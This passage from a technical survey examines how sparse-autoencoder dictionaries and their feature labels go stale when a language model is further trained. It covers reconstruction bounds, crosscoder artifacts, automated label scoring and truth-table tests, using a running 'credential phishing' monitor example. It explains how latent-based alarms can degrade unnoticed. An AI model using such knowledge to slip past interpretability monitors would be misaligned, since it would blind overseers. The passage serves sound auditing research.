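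Here $h$ is an activation vector with the average subtracted, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary in each direction. The error is smallest when the dictionary covers the $k$ directions with the most variance.

Let $P_0$ be the best projection for the old model and $P_t$ the best one for the new model, whose covariance is $\Sigma_t$. The cost of keeping the old dictionary is the difference between their errors on the new model:

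$$S(t) = \mathcal{L}(P_0; \Sigma_t) - \mathcal{L}(P_t; \Sigma_t) = \mathrm{tr}[(P_t - P_0)\Sigma_t]$$

This can't be negative, because $P_t$ is the best projection for the new model. Its size depends on the angles $\Theta_t$ between the two spaces:

$$\gamma_t \lVert \sin \Theta_t \rVert_F^2 \;\le\; S(t) \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\lVert \sin \Theta_t \rVert_F^2$$

The gap $\gamma_t$ is the difference in variance between the weakest direction that $P_t$ covers and the strongest one it leaves out. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest variances in any direction.

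For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has one direction. In the new model, the variance is 4 along the best direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the old dictionary's direction is 60° away from the best one. The old direction captures a variance of $4\cos^2 60° + \sin^2 60° = 1.75$, which is 2.25 less than the best direction captures. Both bounds also equal 2.25.

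The formula doesn't measure trigger drift. If the phishing feature fires on 500 messages instead of 100 but keeps its direction, a dictionary that covered this direction before still covers it. Use drift doesn't affect the formula's value either, since it happens in later layers. Direction drift raises the value, but only if the feature moves out of the space the old dictionary covers.

Even then, an average over all text can hide the change. In the direction drift example, the phishing feature has a value of 0.5 and turns by 60°. If the dictionary covers only the old direction, its squared error rises by $0.5^2 - 0.25^2 \approx 0.19$ on each phishing message. But only 100 of the 100,000 messages activate the feature, so the average error rises by about 0.0002. Even if the dictionary missed the feature completely, its reconstruction score would stay almost the same.

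### Models trained on their own text

Gupte and colleagues measured staleness in two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, that they trained repeatedly on their own output. In each of five generations, they trained the model on about 5 million tokens written by its predecessor. A control model started from the same point and used the same amount of text and the same training settings, but trained on fresh real text in each generation.

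The control matters because any further training can make a dictionary stale. For each measure, the researchers reported "damage", meaning how much worse the result was for the model trained on synthetic text than for its control in the same generation. By the fifth generation, the synthetic Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's, and the synthetic Gemma's was 1.46 times. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

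In Pythia, the researchers studied layer 8 of 12, with dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. When they kept the original dictionary, reconstruction grew steadily worse relative to the control in every configuration, and the number of active latents per token moved steadily further from the control's. The damage was greatest with the largest dictionary. Three dictionary designs, including Matryoshka, showed much the same pattern, so the effect doesn't depend on one design.

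In Gemma, the damage increased with depth, from small at layer 5 to moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. This complicates audits because abstract features such as phishing are more likely to be in the deeper layers. The calculation above doesn't explain why those layers drift more.

When the researchers trained the old dictionary further on each new model, most of the damage to reconstruction disappeared in both Pythia and Gemma. This is what the formula predicts if staleness caused it. If $D$ is the difference in reconstruction error between the synthetic model and its control, then

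$$D_{\text{old}} - D_{\text{adapted}} = S_{\text{synthetic}} - S_{\text{real}}$$

so adapting the dictionary removes exactly the extra staleness in the synthetic model.

The subtraction isolates the effect of synthetic text, whereas an auditor usually needs to know the dictionary's total staleness after ordinary training. Damage of zero doesn't mean that the old dictionary is still good, because it may be equally stale for the control. Pythia's control changed noticeably, with its perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30 before levelling off. The experiment also used only one training run per lineage, and the researchers warn against comparing effect sizes between Pythia and Gemma, because lower numerical precision may have made Gemma's updates smaller.

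### What adapting the dictionary restores

Good reconstruction after adaptation doesn't guarantee that the latents are as useful as before. In the simplified dictionary, suppose the adapted directions span the same space as the old ones but have turned within it. If $Q$ is the rotation, the new directions are $W' = WQ$, and

$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The reconstruction is therefore the same for every input, but the latent values change from $z$ to $z' = Q^\top z$.

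Suppose one latent has a value of 0.5 on phishing messages and another has 0.5 on prize offers. After a rotation of 45°, the two kinds of message look like this:

| | Old latents | Latents after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing message | $(0.5,\ 0)$ | $(0.35,\ -0.35)$ |
| Prize offer | $(0,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.35,\ 0.35)$ |

The first latent now has the same value on both, so an alarm based only on this latent can't distinguish them. A probe that uses both latents still can, just by subtracting the second value from the first.

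This particular rotation is harder to produce in a real sparse autoencoder, because it needs two active latents where one was enough, and negative values that a ReLU doesn't allow. The argument shows that reconstruction can recover without the latents recovering, but not that this usually happens.

In Pythia, information apparently remained available over the generations but became less concentrated in individual latents. Gupte and colleagues trained probes on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text. Some probes could use only the one, two or five most informative latents, while others could use them all. The restricted probes got progressively worse over the generations, especially those with a single latent, and adapting the dictionary didn't eliminate the decline. Probes that used every latent declined little or not at all.

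This kind of loss matters for monitoring because an alarm on a single phishing latent works like a one-latent probe. The alarm can get worse even when reconstruction and the full probe look fine.

Gemma didn't show the same consistent loss. Damage to the restricted probes was clearest in the middle layer, and adaptation repaired much of it. Two other tests switched latents off in both models. The first removed latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a task about professions, and measured whether a classifier then did better. It showed lasting damage in both models. The second measured whether removing the latents for one class harmed only that class's probe, and it showed no clear pattern. These results are too mixed to support a general rule, but they show that an auditor can't use reconstruction to decide whether adapted latents are still reliable.

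*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than dictionaries for base models, but the base models' dictionaries were far better for detecting machine-written text. Both the models and the dictionaries differed, so the dictionaries alone may not explain the result.

Synthetic data allows a more direct comparison because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, hierarchies and superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used it to compare four dictionary designs. One explained 89% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest latents was only 0.49. The best design explained 95% and reached a similarity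 of 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also describe a more flexible encoder that uses interference from superposition to improve reconstruction without learning the true features.

An auditor who adapts a dictionary has to check the labels again, because nothing in the dictionary's training makes a latent keep its meaning, even if it keeps its number, as it does in SAE-Track.

### Small changes that switch latents on and off

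Keeping the old dictionary avoids this problem because its latents and directions stay fixed. But the latents can exaggerate a small change in the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples from MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models on 100 test examples, using a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

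| Layer | Activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper's introduction gives different latent similarities for the same task (0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 at layers 7, 13 and 22) but doesn't state the dictionary's size.

The paper concludes that meaning changes greatly even though the activations stay stable. However, the latent similarity could also fall because many latents cross their thresholds. Each latent in these dictionaries is zero until its input exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in the input can switch it on or off.

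Suppose every threshold is 1, and a message gives ten latents an input of 1.05 and four others an input of 0.95. After fine-tuning, the inputs to four of the ten drop to 0.95 and the inputs to the four others rise to 1.05. The 14 inputs before and after fine-tuning have a cosine similarity of 0.997. But only six of the ten active latents are the same as before, so the cosine similarity of the latent values is only 0.6. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of the 14 latents needs a new label.

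This example is extreme because real latents are often well above their thresholds and the strongest ones affect cosine similarity most. Threshold crossings can therefore explain some of the fall to 0.557, but the published figures don't show how much.

As a control, researchers could add random noise to the original activations, equal in size to the change from fine-tuning, and measure the latent similarity again. If noise also lowered it to about 0.56, the low figure wouldn't be evidence of a change in meaning. The study doesn't report this test. It does shift the original activations along the main directions of change and count the latents that switch on or off, but it compares these directions only with one another, not with random ones. Repeating the measurement with three dictionary sizes doesn't settle the question, since all three dictionaries have thresholds.

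Another useful check is to compare the latents' inputs before the threshold is applied. *From Weights to Features* does this in one version of its training method, because a value of zero doesn't show how close a latent is to firing. In the example above, the comparison would give 0.997 instead of 0.6.

The activation similarity can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a real change. Suppose each activation vector has a constant part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning rotates the second part until its similarity with the original is 0.6, the similarity of the whole vectors is still $(9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96$. The dictionary subtracts a constant before it computes the latents, so it may still respond to this change.

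The study's conclusion that safety training, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly affects early layers also needs care. It reports 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the researchers collected the ten most frequently switched latents for each direction they flagged as unusual, so the counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Latent similarity was lower at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), so by that measure the later layer changed more.

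*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* provides further evidence that latents can change when the activations hardly do. It applies a dictionary for the original CLIP model to several fine-tuned versions. In the table, CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in another, with 1 as a perfect match. Overlap is the share of the original model's latents that remain active after fine-tuning.

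| Model | CKA with the original | Unexplained variance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes in activations | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on new latents | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the unexplained variance is above 1, so the reconstruction is worse than no reconstruction. The paper interprets the low overlap as the loss of about 80% of the model's concepts. But a dictionary that fits this badly can't show which concepts the model has lost, because some may only have moved to new directions.

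In the model trained with a penalty on changes in activations, the dictionary fits almost as well as before, but a third of the latents are no longer active. The paper treats this lower overlap in active latents as evidence that the model has adapted its features. That may be right, but the dictionary keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents, so a small change can swap the weakest one it keeps with the strongest one it leaves out. Such swaps would also lower the overlap, and the paper's comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

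### Crosscoders

Fitting one dictionary to both models avoids favouring either. A crosscoder does this by giving each latent a single value but a separate direction in each model. Let $h^A$ and $h^B$ be the old and new models' activations on the same token. In a common form,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^A h^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B h^B + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h}^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A z + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B z + b^B$$

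Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are latent $i$'s directions in the two models. If one of them has length zero, the latent appears to belong only to the other model.

This design suits direction drift, because the same latent can have different directions in the two models. Trigger drift is harder to recognise. In the running example, the old phishing feature has a value of 0.5 on 100 messages, while the new one has a value of 1.5 on those messages and 0.5 on 400 others. One latent can't fit both models, because it has only one value per message. The crosscoder would need a shared latent for the 100 messages and another, with a direction only in the new model, for the other 400. An auditor might then report that training added a feature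 when it had lowered the threshold of an old one. The two latents would have the same direction in the new model, which could reveal the mistake.

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature has strength $s$ in the old model and 1 in the new one, and fix its latent's value at 1. If the latent's direction in the old model has length $a$, that model contributes

$$(s - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

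to the loss. This is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, or at $a = 0$ if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$, the length is zero. The latent appears to belong only to the new model, although the feature was already present and merely became stronger.

A feature with equal strength in both models can cause a similar error. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, the new model will seem to have lost one feature and gained another.

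Minder, Dumas and colleagues addressed this kind of problem in a 2025 paper, *Overcoming sparsity artifacts in crosscoders to interpret chat-tuning*. The calculations above suggest two corrections. One is to replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Training then no longer penalizes longer directions, so the old model's direction keeps its length of 0.2, and a shared latent counts as one toward the limit, where separate latents would count as two.

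The other is to test each apparently new latent on the old model. An auditor can look for the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the old model's activations:

$$\min_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\lVert h^A - \beta z_i d_i^B \rVert_2^2$$

In the first example, $\beta$ would be 0.2 instead of zero if no other features were active, so the feature wasn't new. In a real model, other features active on the same messages could also raise $\beta$, and a change in the feature's direction could lower it. The auditor should first subtract what the other latents explain and allow for a change of direction.

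Neither correction prevents the false merges described earlier. If urgency and login requests usually occur together in both models, a crosscoder can still use one fewer active latent by combining them.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a simpler shared dictionary, in a method called Fixed-SAE Track. The method pools activations from the original model and every copy saved during training, fits one ordinary sparse autoencoder to them, and applies it to each copy. Each latent therefore has the same direction in every copy, whereas in a crosscoder the direction can differ between copies.

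For latent $f$, $N$ examples and a final copy $T$, the paper's measure of drift is

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0), \qquad \bar{a}_f(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i,f}^{(t)}$$

The paper calls a latent "amplified" if $\Delta_f$ is positive and "suppressed" if it is negative. It also records the firing rate, the share of examples on which the latent is active.

The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded correct answers in the required format. The dictionary had 12,288 latents, with 32 active at a time. Changes were gradual and mostly limited to about ten latents. The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The latents that training amplified mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting, while those it suppressed responded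 more to the content of the problems. Adding the amplified directions to the original model reproduced most of the improvement in formatting.

The short reinforcement learning run plausibly changed mainly how the model presents its answers, because accuracy rose much more when answers had to be in the required format than when any format was acceptable. The evidence about individual latents is weaker. The dictionary leaves about 52% of the variance unexplained, so important changes could be in the part it doesn't capture. The researchers also measured drift at the last token of the prompt but interpreted the latents from tokens the model generated later, where the latents may behave differently.

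The reported drift sizes are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives 0.060 as the maximum at layer 27 but elsewhere lists drifts of 0.47 and 0.81 for one latent in two training runs. Different scaling might explain this, but the paper doesn't mention it.

The drifts from different training methods agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. Changing the dictionary's design also changed the latents. Among the sparse designs, the most amplified directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. The general shift towards formatting looks more reliable than the identity of any particular latent.

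A shared dictionary should be able to represent features that appear during training. But if a feature appears only in the last of 13 saved copies, at most one thirteenth of the pooled data contains it, and the dictionary may not give it a latent. The paper announces a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new features. It reports no results from it, so we don't know how reliably the method would detect new features.

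### What average activation says about the phishing feature

When training lowers the phishing feature's threshold, $\Delta_f$ is $0.0035 - 0.0005 = 0.003$, so Fixed-SAE Track would label the feature "amplified". That label doesn't show that the feature now responds to different messages. The table compares this case with the earlier sevenfold scaling and with a new case, in which the feature stops firing on the original 100 messages and fires just as strongly on 100 others. The last column gives the drift measure from *From Weights to Features*.

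| Change | $\Delta_f$ | Firing rate afterwards | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiplied by seven | 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| Lower threshold | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 100 different messages | 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Neither $\Delta_f$ nor the firing rate (0.1% before training) detects the third case, in which the feature's meaning may have changed completely. The average absolute change does, because increases on some messages can't cancel decreases on others.

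An auditor cannot tell from these numbers whether the label "credential phishing" still fits. Suppose 400 more messages activate the feature after the threshold falls. If they are phishing attempts that the feature used to miss, such as calm requests for a password from a stranger, the label fits all 500 messages and training has improved the feature. If they are urgent notes from colleagues about shared passwords, the label fits only 100. All three measures are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to read the messages.

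Rare features are also easy to overlook in a ranking by drift. A feature that fires on 0.1% of messages would need to increase by 60 on each of them to reach a drift of 0.060. An auditor who examines only the latents with the largest average changes would probably miss the phishing feature.

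## Testing whether a feature's label still fits

To check whether the label "credential phishing" still fits, an auditor has to read some of the messages that activate the feature, and the answer depends heavily on which ones they read. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so instead of reading the messages themselves, auditors usually have one language model write the labels and another check them.

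### How language models write and score labels

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source version of this process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed 40 short excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a brief description. They estimate that labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

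The next step is to test whether someone who has only the label can predict when the latent fires. In the older method, simulation, a language model predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper tests, including these two:

- In detection, the scoring model reads the label and some excerpts, and decides for each excerpt whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
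- In fuzzing, the scoring model reads excerpts with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.

A label can score well in fuzzing but worse in detection. For example, if a latent fires on "password" only in requests, the label "the word 'password'" identifies the right token but not the right messages. With Llama 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 with detection, about $680 with fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 with simulation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of the labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

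Typical labels are far from perfect even before any drift. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports an average detection score of 0.72 on 100 texts that activate each latent and 100 that don't, where guessing would give 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports similar medians, 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. With 200 texts, a score of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of less than 0.09 in a label's score between two versions of a model could be due to chance.

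### Precision and recall

A label can fail in two ways. Let $F$ be the set of messages on which the latent fires and $L$ the set of messages that fit the label. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit its label, and recall is the share of messages fitting the label on which the feature fires. When training lowers the phishing feature's threshold, precision falls from 100% to 20%, while recall stays at 100%. When the feature's constituents weaken and it stops firing, recall falls to zero.

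Some researchers swap these two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of when the latent fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad explanations have "good recall but poor precision". Such a label has good precision and poor recall by the definitions above. If the label for the phishing latent were "messages about accounts", nearly every firing would fit it, but the latent would not fire on most messages about accounts.

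Measuring recall requires a list of all the messages that fit the label. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can calculate the precision and recall of every latent in their benchmark because they generated the data and know when each true feature is present. Nobody has such a list for a real model, so recall is much harder to measure than precision.

### Strongest examples and random ones

After the phishing feature's threshold falls, its label still gets a perfect score on a detection test that uses the feature's 100 strongest firings and 100 messages on which it doesn't fire, assuming the scoring model makes no mistakes. If the test uses 100 random firings instead of the strongest, about 80 of them don't fit the label, and the score drops to about 60%.

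Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this in a test on more than 500 latents. Labels written from the strongest examples were more specific and better at ruling out texts that don't activate the latent, but they covered fewer of the weaker firings. The researchers would have missed this gap if they had scored the labels only on strong examples. Labels written from examples of all strengths were sometimes too broad to be useful. The type of dictionary also seems to matter. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), labels for transcoder latents stayed more accurate on weak firings than labels for autoencoder latents did.

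The choice of text can mislead in a similar way. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a neuron or direction in BERT, an older language model, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complicated. This happens partly because any common collection of text covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Sampling firings at random doesn't help if the collection is too narrow, so the sample should come from the text the model will actually process.

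With the right text, random sampling finds large drifts very quickly. If a share $s$ of firings doesn't fit the label, the chance that $n$ random firings include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

For the phishing feature, $s = 0.8$. An auditor who reads one random firing has an 80% chance of seeing the problem, and reading three raises the chance to 99%. Smaller drifts take more reading. If only 1% of firings don't fit the label, the auditor needs to read 299 for a 95% chance of seeing one. For small $s$, the number needed for a 95% chance is roughly $3/s$. The formula assumes the firings are plentiful. If there are only 500 in total and the auditor never reads the same one twice, 225 are enough for the same 95% chance.

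One firing that doesn't fit the label is informative only if the label fitted every firing before training, which is unusual. Suppose 5% of firings didn't fit before training and 10% don't fit now. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs about 435 random firings from each version of the model. Applying this test to 10,000 unchanged latents would flag about 500 of them by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the common ways of validating latents don't control for this. An auditor can reduce the number of false positives by testing only the latents that matter for the conclusion, or by testing flagged latents again on new messages.

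A purely random sample can still miss a change that affects only a few unusually strong or weak firings. Paulo and colleagues therefore scored labels on ten firings from each tenth of the range. For the phishing feature after drift, only the firings from the top two tenths would fit the label, so the auditor would also learn that the problem lies in the weaker firings.

### Several descriptions for one feature

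Once the sample includes messages that don't fit the label, a single short phrase may no longer be enough to describe the feature. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each neuron or latent five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster from the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations.

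Among 100,000 messages, the top 1% would include all 500 firings of the drifted phishing feature. Urgent notes from colleagues and advertisements from strangers would probably form separate clusters, so PRISM should reveal this drift. PRISM would be less useful for a latent that fires on 10% of messages, because nine tenths of the firings would fall outside the sample.

Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having a language model write ten texts to match it and comparing these with 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a matching text activates the neuron or latent more strongly than a random one, so a useless description should score about 0.5.

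| | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column overstates PRISM's performance, because the best of five scores is high partly by luck. With ten matching texts, the best of five meaningless descriptions would average about 0.61 if their scores were independent. The result for GPT-2 XL is well above that, so at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something real. For latents, PRISM did no better than a single description. Latents may have fewer separate meanings than neurons, but the test may also suit them badly, because most texts leave a latent at exactly zero and the published formula counts a tie as a failure.

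*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) takes a more experimental approach, in which a language-model agent proposes several explanations of a latent, tests and ranks them, and can use the results to propose better ones. This should help with a feature whose meaning has changed, provided the tests include inputs that activate the feature only weakly.

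### Why missed cases are harder to find

An auditor can easily collect false firings by recording every message that activates the latent, but finding missed cases requires searching all the messages that don't activate it.

Suppose the phishing feature now fires on only 50 of the 100 phishing messages and on nothing else. The other 50 are among the 99,950 silent messages. By the formula above, an auditor who reads silent messages at random needs to read about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding one missed case. If instead half of the feature's firings were false, reading five random firings would be enough. A detection test would probably miss the problem too, because a sample of 100 silent messages would contain only 0.05 missed cases on average. The label would keep a nearly perfect score even though the feature misses half the phishing messages.

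It takes less work to start from messages that should activate the latent and check whether they do. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this without labels, because a missed case could otherwise be due to a bad label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the share of these that activated the latent, which they call the latent's sensitivity.

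They applied the test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 (about 6%) were unreliable, firing on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The new texts don't seem to be the cause. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples. Absorption is one known cause of such misses.

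The true share of unreliable latents could be higher, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. In the widest dictionaries, this removed 79% of the latents. Either rule could exclude a phishing latent, since phishing is rare and the sender's address may be far from the request.

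In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested latents with paraphrases instead of new texts. They studied GPT-2 dictionaries that keep only the $k$ strongest latents. As they increased both $k$ and the dictionary's size, the share of paraphrases that still activated a rare latent (one that fires between 0.5% and 5% of the time) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common latents, the share stayed above 0.95.

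Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and the dictionary's size separately. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while the dictionary's size made little difference. With a larger $k$, more latents are close to the cutoff, where a slight rewording can push them below a competitor. Paraphrasing switched off 94% of the latents nearest the cutoff but fewer than 1% of those farthest from it. A new training objective that keeps active latents ranked above these competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by about nine percentage points on new texts.

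These results conflict with Tian and colleagues' findings. In their tests, larger dictionaries were less sensitive, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 at a million latents and 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000. Dictionaries with more active latents were more sensitive. The two studies used different models and kinds of test text, and Tian and colleagues left out the rarest latents, but it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. An auditor therefore can't predict a latent's sensitivity from the dictionary's settings and has to measure it.

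An auditor can test for drift by writing test messages from examples collected before training and running them through both versions of the model. If a latent fired on 65% of the messages before training and fires on 64% now, its misses probably come from a fault the dictionary already had. Messages written from the latent's current examples would not test for drift, because those examples change along with the feature.

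### A truth table for the constituents

An auditor who knows a merged feature's constituents can test for both false firings and missed cases with a small set of constructed messages. The phishing feature has three constituents, each of which can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. The auditor writes messages for each combination and records the feature's value before and after training.

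| Example message | Urgent | Login request | Unknown sender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague shares a lunch menu | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague needs the slides now | yes | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague calmly asks for a shared password | no | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger sends a newsletter | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| A colleague urgently asks for a shared password | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.5 |
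| A stranger advertises a "last chance" sale | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| A stranger calmly asks for a password | no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| A stranger urgently asks for a password | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The table shows that the feature used to require all three constituents and now requires any two. The auditor can write a new label from this result, so it is more useful than a list of wrong firings. If the old latent does not fire in any row, the constituents may have weakened or the feature may have moved to a new direction, and the auditor needs further tests to tell which. Use drift does not change the table.

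Each row needs more than one message, because real messages vary in strength and subject. With 20 messages per row, the test needs 160. If the feature doesn't fire on any of a row's 20 messages, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it fires on less than 14% of such messages. It helps to make the rows by editing the same 20 messages, adding or removing one constituent at a time, so that the rows don't also differ in topic or length.

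The number of rows doubles with each constituent. Five constituents need 32 rows and ten need 1,024, or 20,480 messages at 20 per row. A conjunction needs fewer rows if adding a constituent never turns the feature off. The auditor then needs only the row with every constituent and the rows with exactly one missing, because a feature that is off whenever one constituent is missing must also be off when several are missing. With ten constituents, this takes 11 rows and 220 messages.

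### When a constituent is unknown

The truth table covers only the constituents the auditor thought of. In the earlier example, a recent attack on the user's account is a fourth constituent, and the auditor would miss it if none of the table's messages mentioned such an attack.

If a quarter of the test messages mention an attack, the feature will fire on about a quarter of the messages in each row with two constituents. A mixed row like this is a sign that the table is missing something, and comparing the messages that activate the feature with those that don't may reveal what it is. So it's worth varying everything that isn't under test, and also reading a random sample of messages that activate the feature in real use.

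An older method builds logical descriptions from existing data, which avoids having to write a message for every combination. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied a network that recognises scenes in photographs. They started from a list of human-annotated concepts and searched for the formula, built with AND, OR and NOT, that best matched where each neuron was active. Their score divides the area where the neuron and the formula are both active by the area where at least one is:

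$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F \cup L|}$$

For the phishing feature, the formula "urgent AND login request AND unknown sender" scores 1 before the threshold falls and $100/500 = 0.2$ afterwards.

One neuron in the scene network had the label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the score to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some improvement is unsurprising, because searching more formulas tends to find a better match, and even the best formulas left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Still, the formulas were informative. Mu and Andreas judged that 69% of a random sample of 128 neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some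 unrelated ones.

Like the truth table, the method is weak when a concept is missing. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but Mu and Andreas recognised it as a detector of vertical rails, which the data had no annotation for. Their cutoff could also hide drift, because they counted each neuron as active only on the strongest 0.5% of its activations. If an auditor counted the phishing feature as active only on its strongest 0.1%, they would count the same 100 messages before and after the threshold fell.

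### Latents that switch off when the text gains a detail

The truth table's shortcut works only if adding a constituent never turns the feature off. This may be true of the network's feature but not of the latent the auditor reads. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) gave several language models short sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then added compatible adjectives, like "yellow". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for the noun should stay on. But typically 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off, and the share grew with each adjective.

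Absorption probably explains part of this, since a latent for yellow shovels could replace the one for shovels. But Matryoshka dictionaries, whose design reduces absorption, lost latents at broadly similar rates. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network, usually on the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% of these latents' inputs at the noun were close to zero instead of strongly negative, which suggests that the signal had faded there rather than been suppressed.

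In the phishing table, adding urgency to a stranger's password request could therefore switch off the latent even if the network's feature grew stronger. An auditor who tests all eight rows would see this, but one who uses the shortcut could mistake it for a missing constituent. Bolik and colleagues tested only nouns with adjectives, so the effect may be smaller for whole messages. An auditor can partly guard against it by checking the latent at every token in the message and recording both its input before the threshold and its final value. If a drop appears in both versions of the model, it is then more likely to come from the dictionary or the wording than from the latest training.

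## Tracing what feeds a merged feature and what it does

A truth table shows which messages activate the phishing feature, but not how the network computes it or whether the model still warns anyone when it fires. To find out, an auditor has to trace the feature's inputs and change its value.

### How an attribution graph assigns contributions

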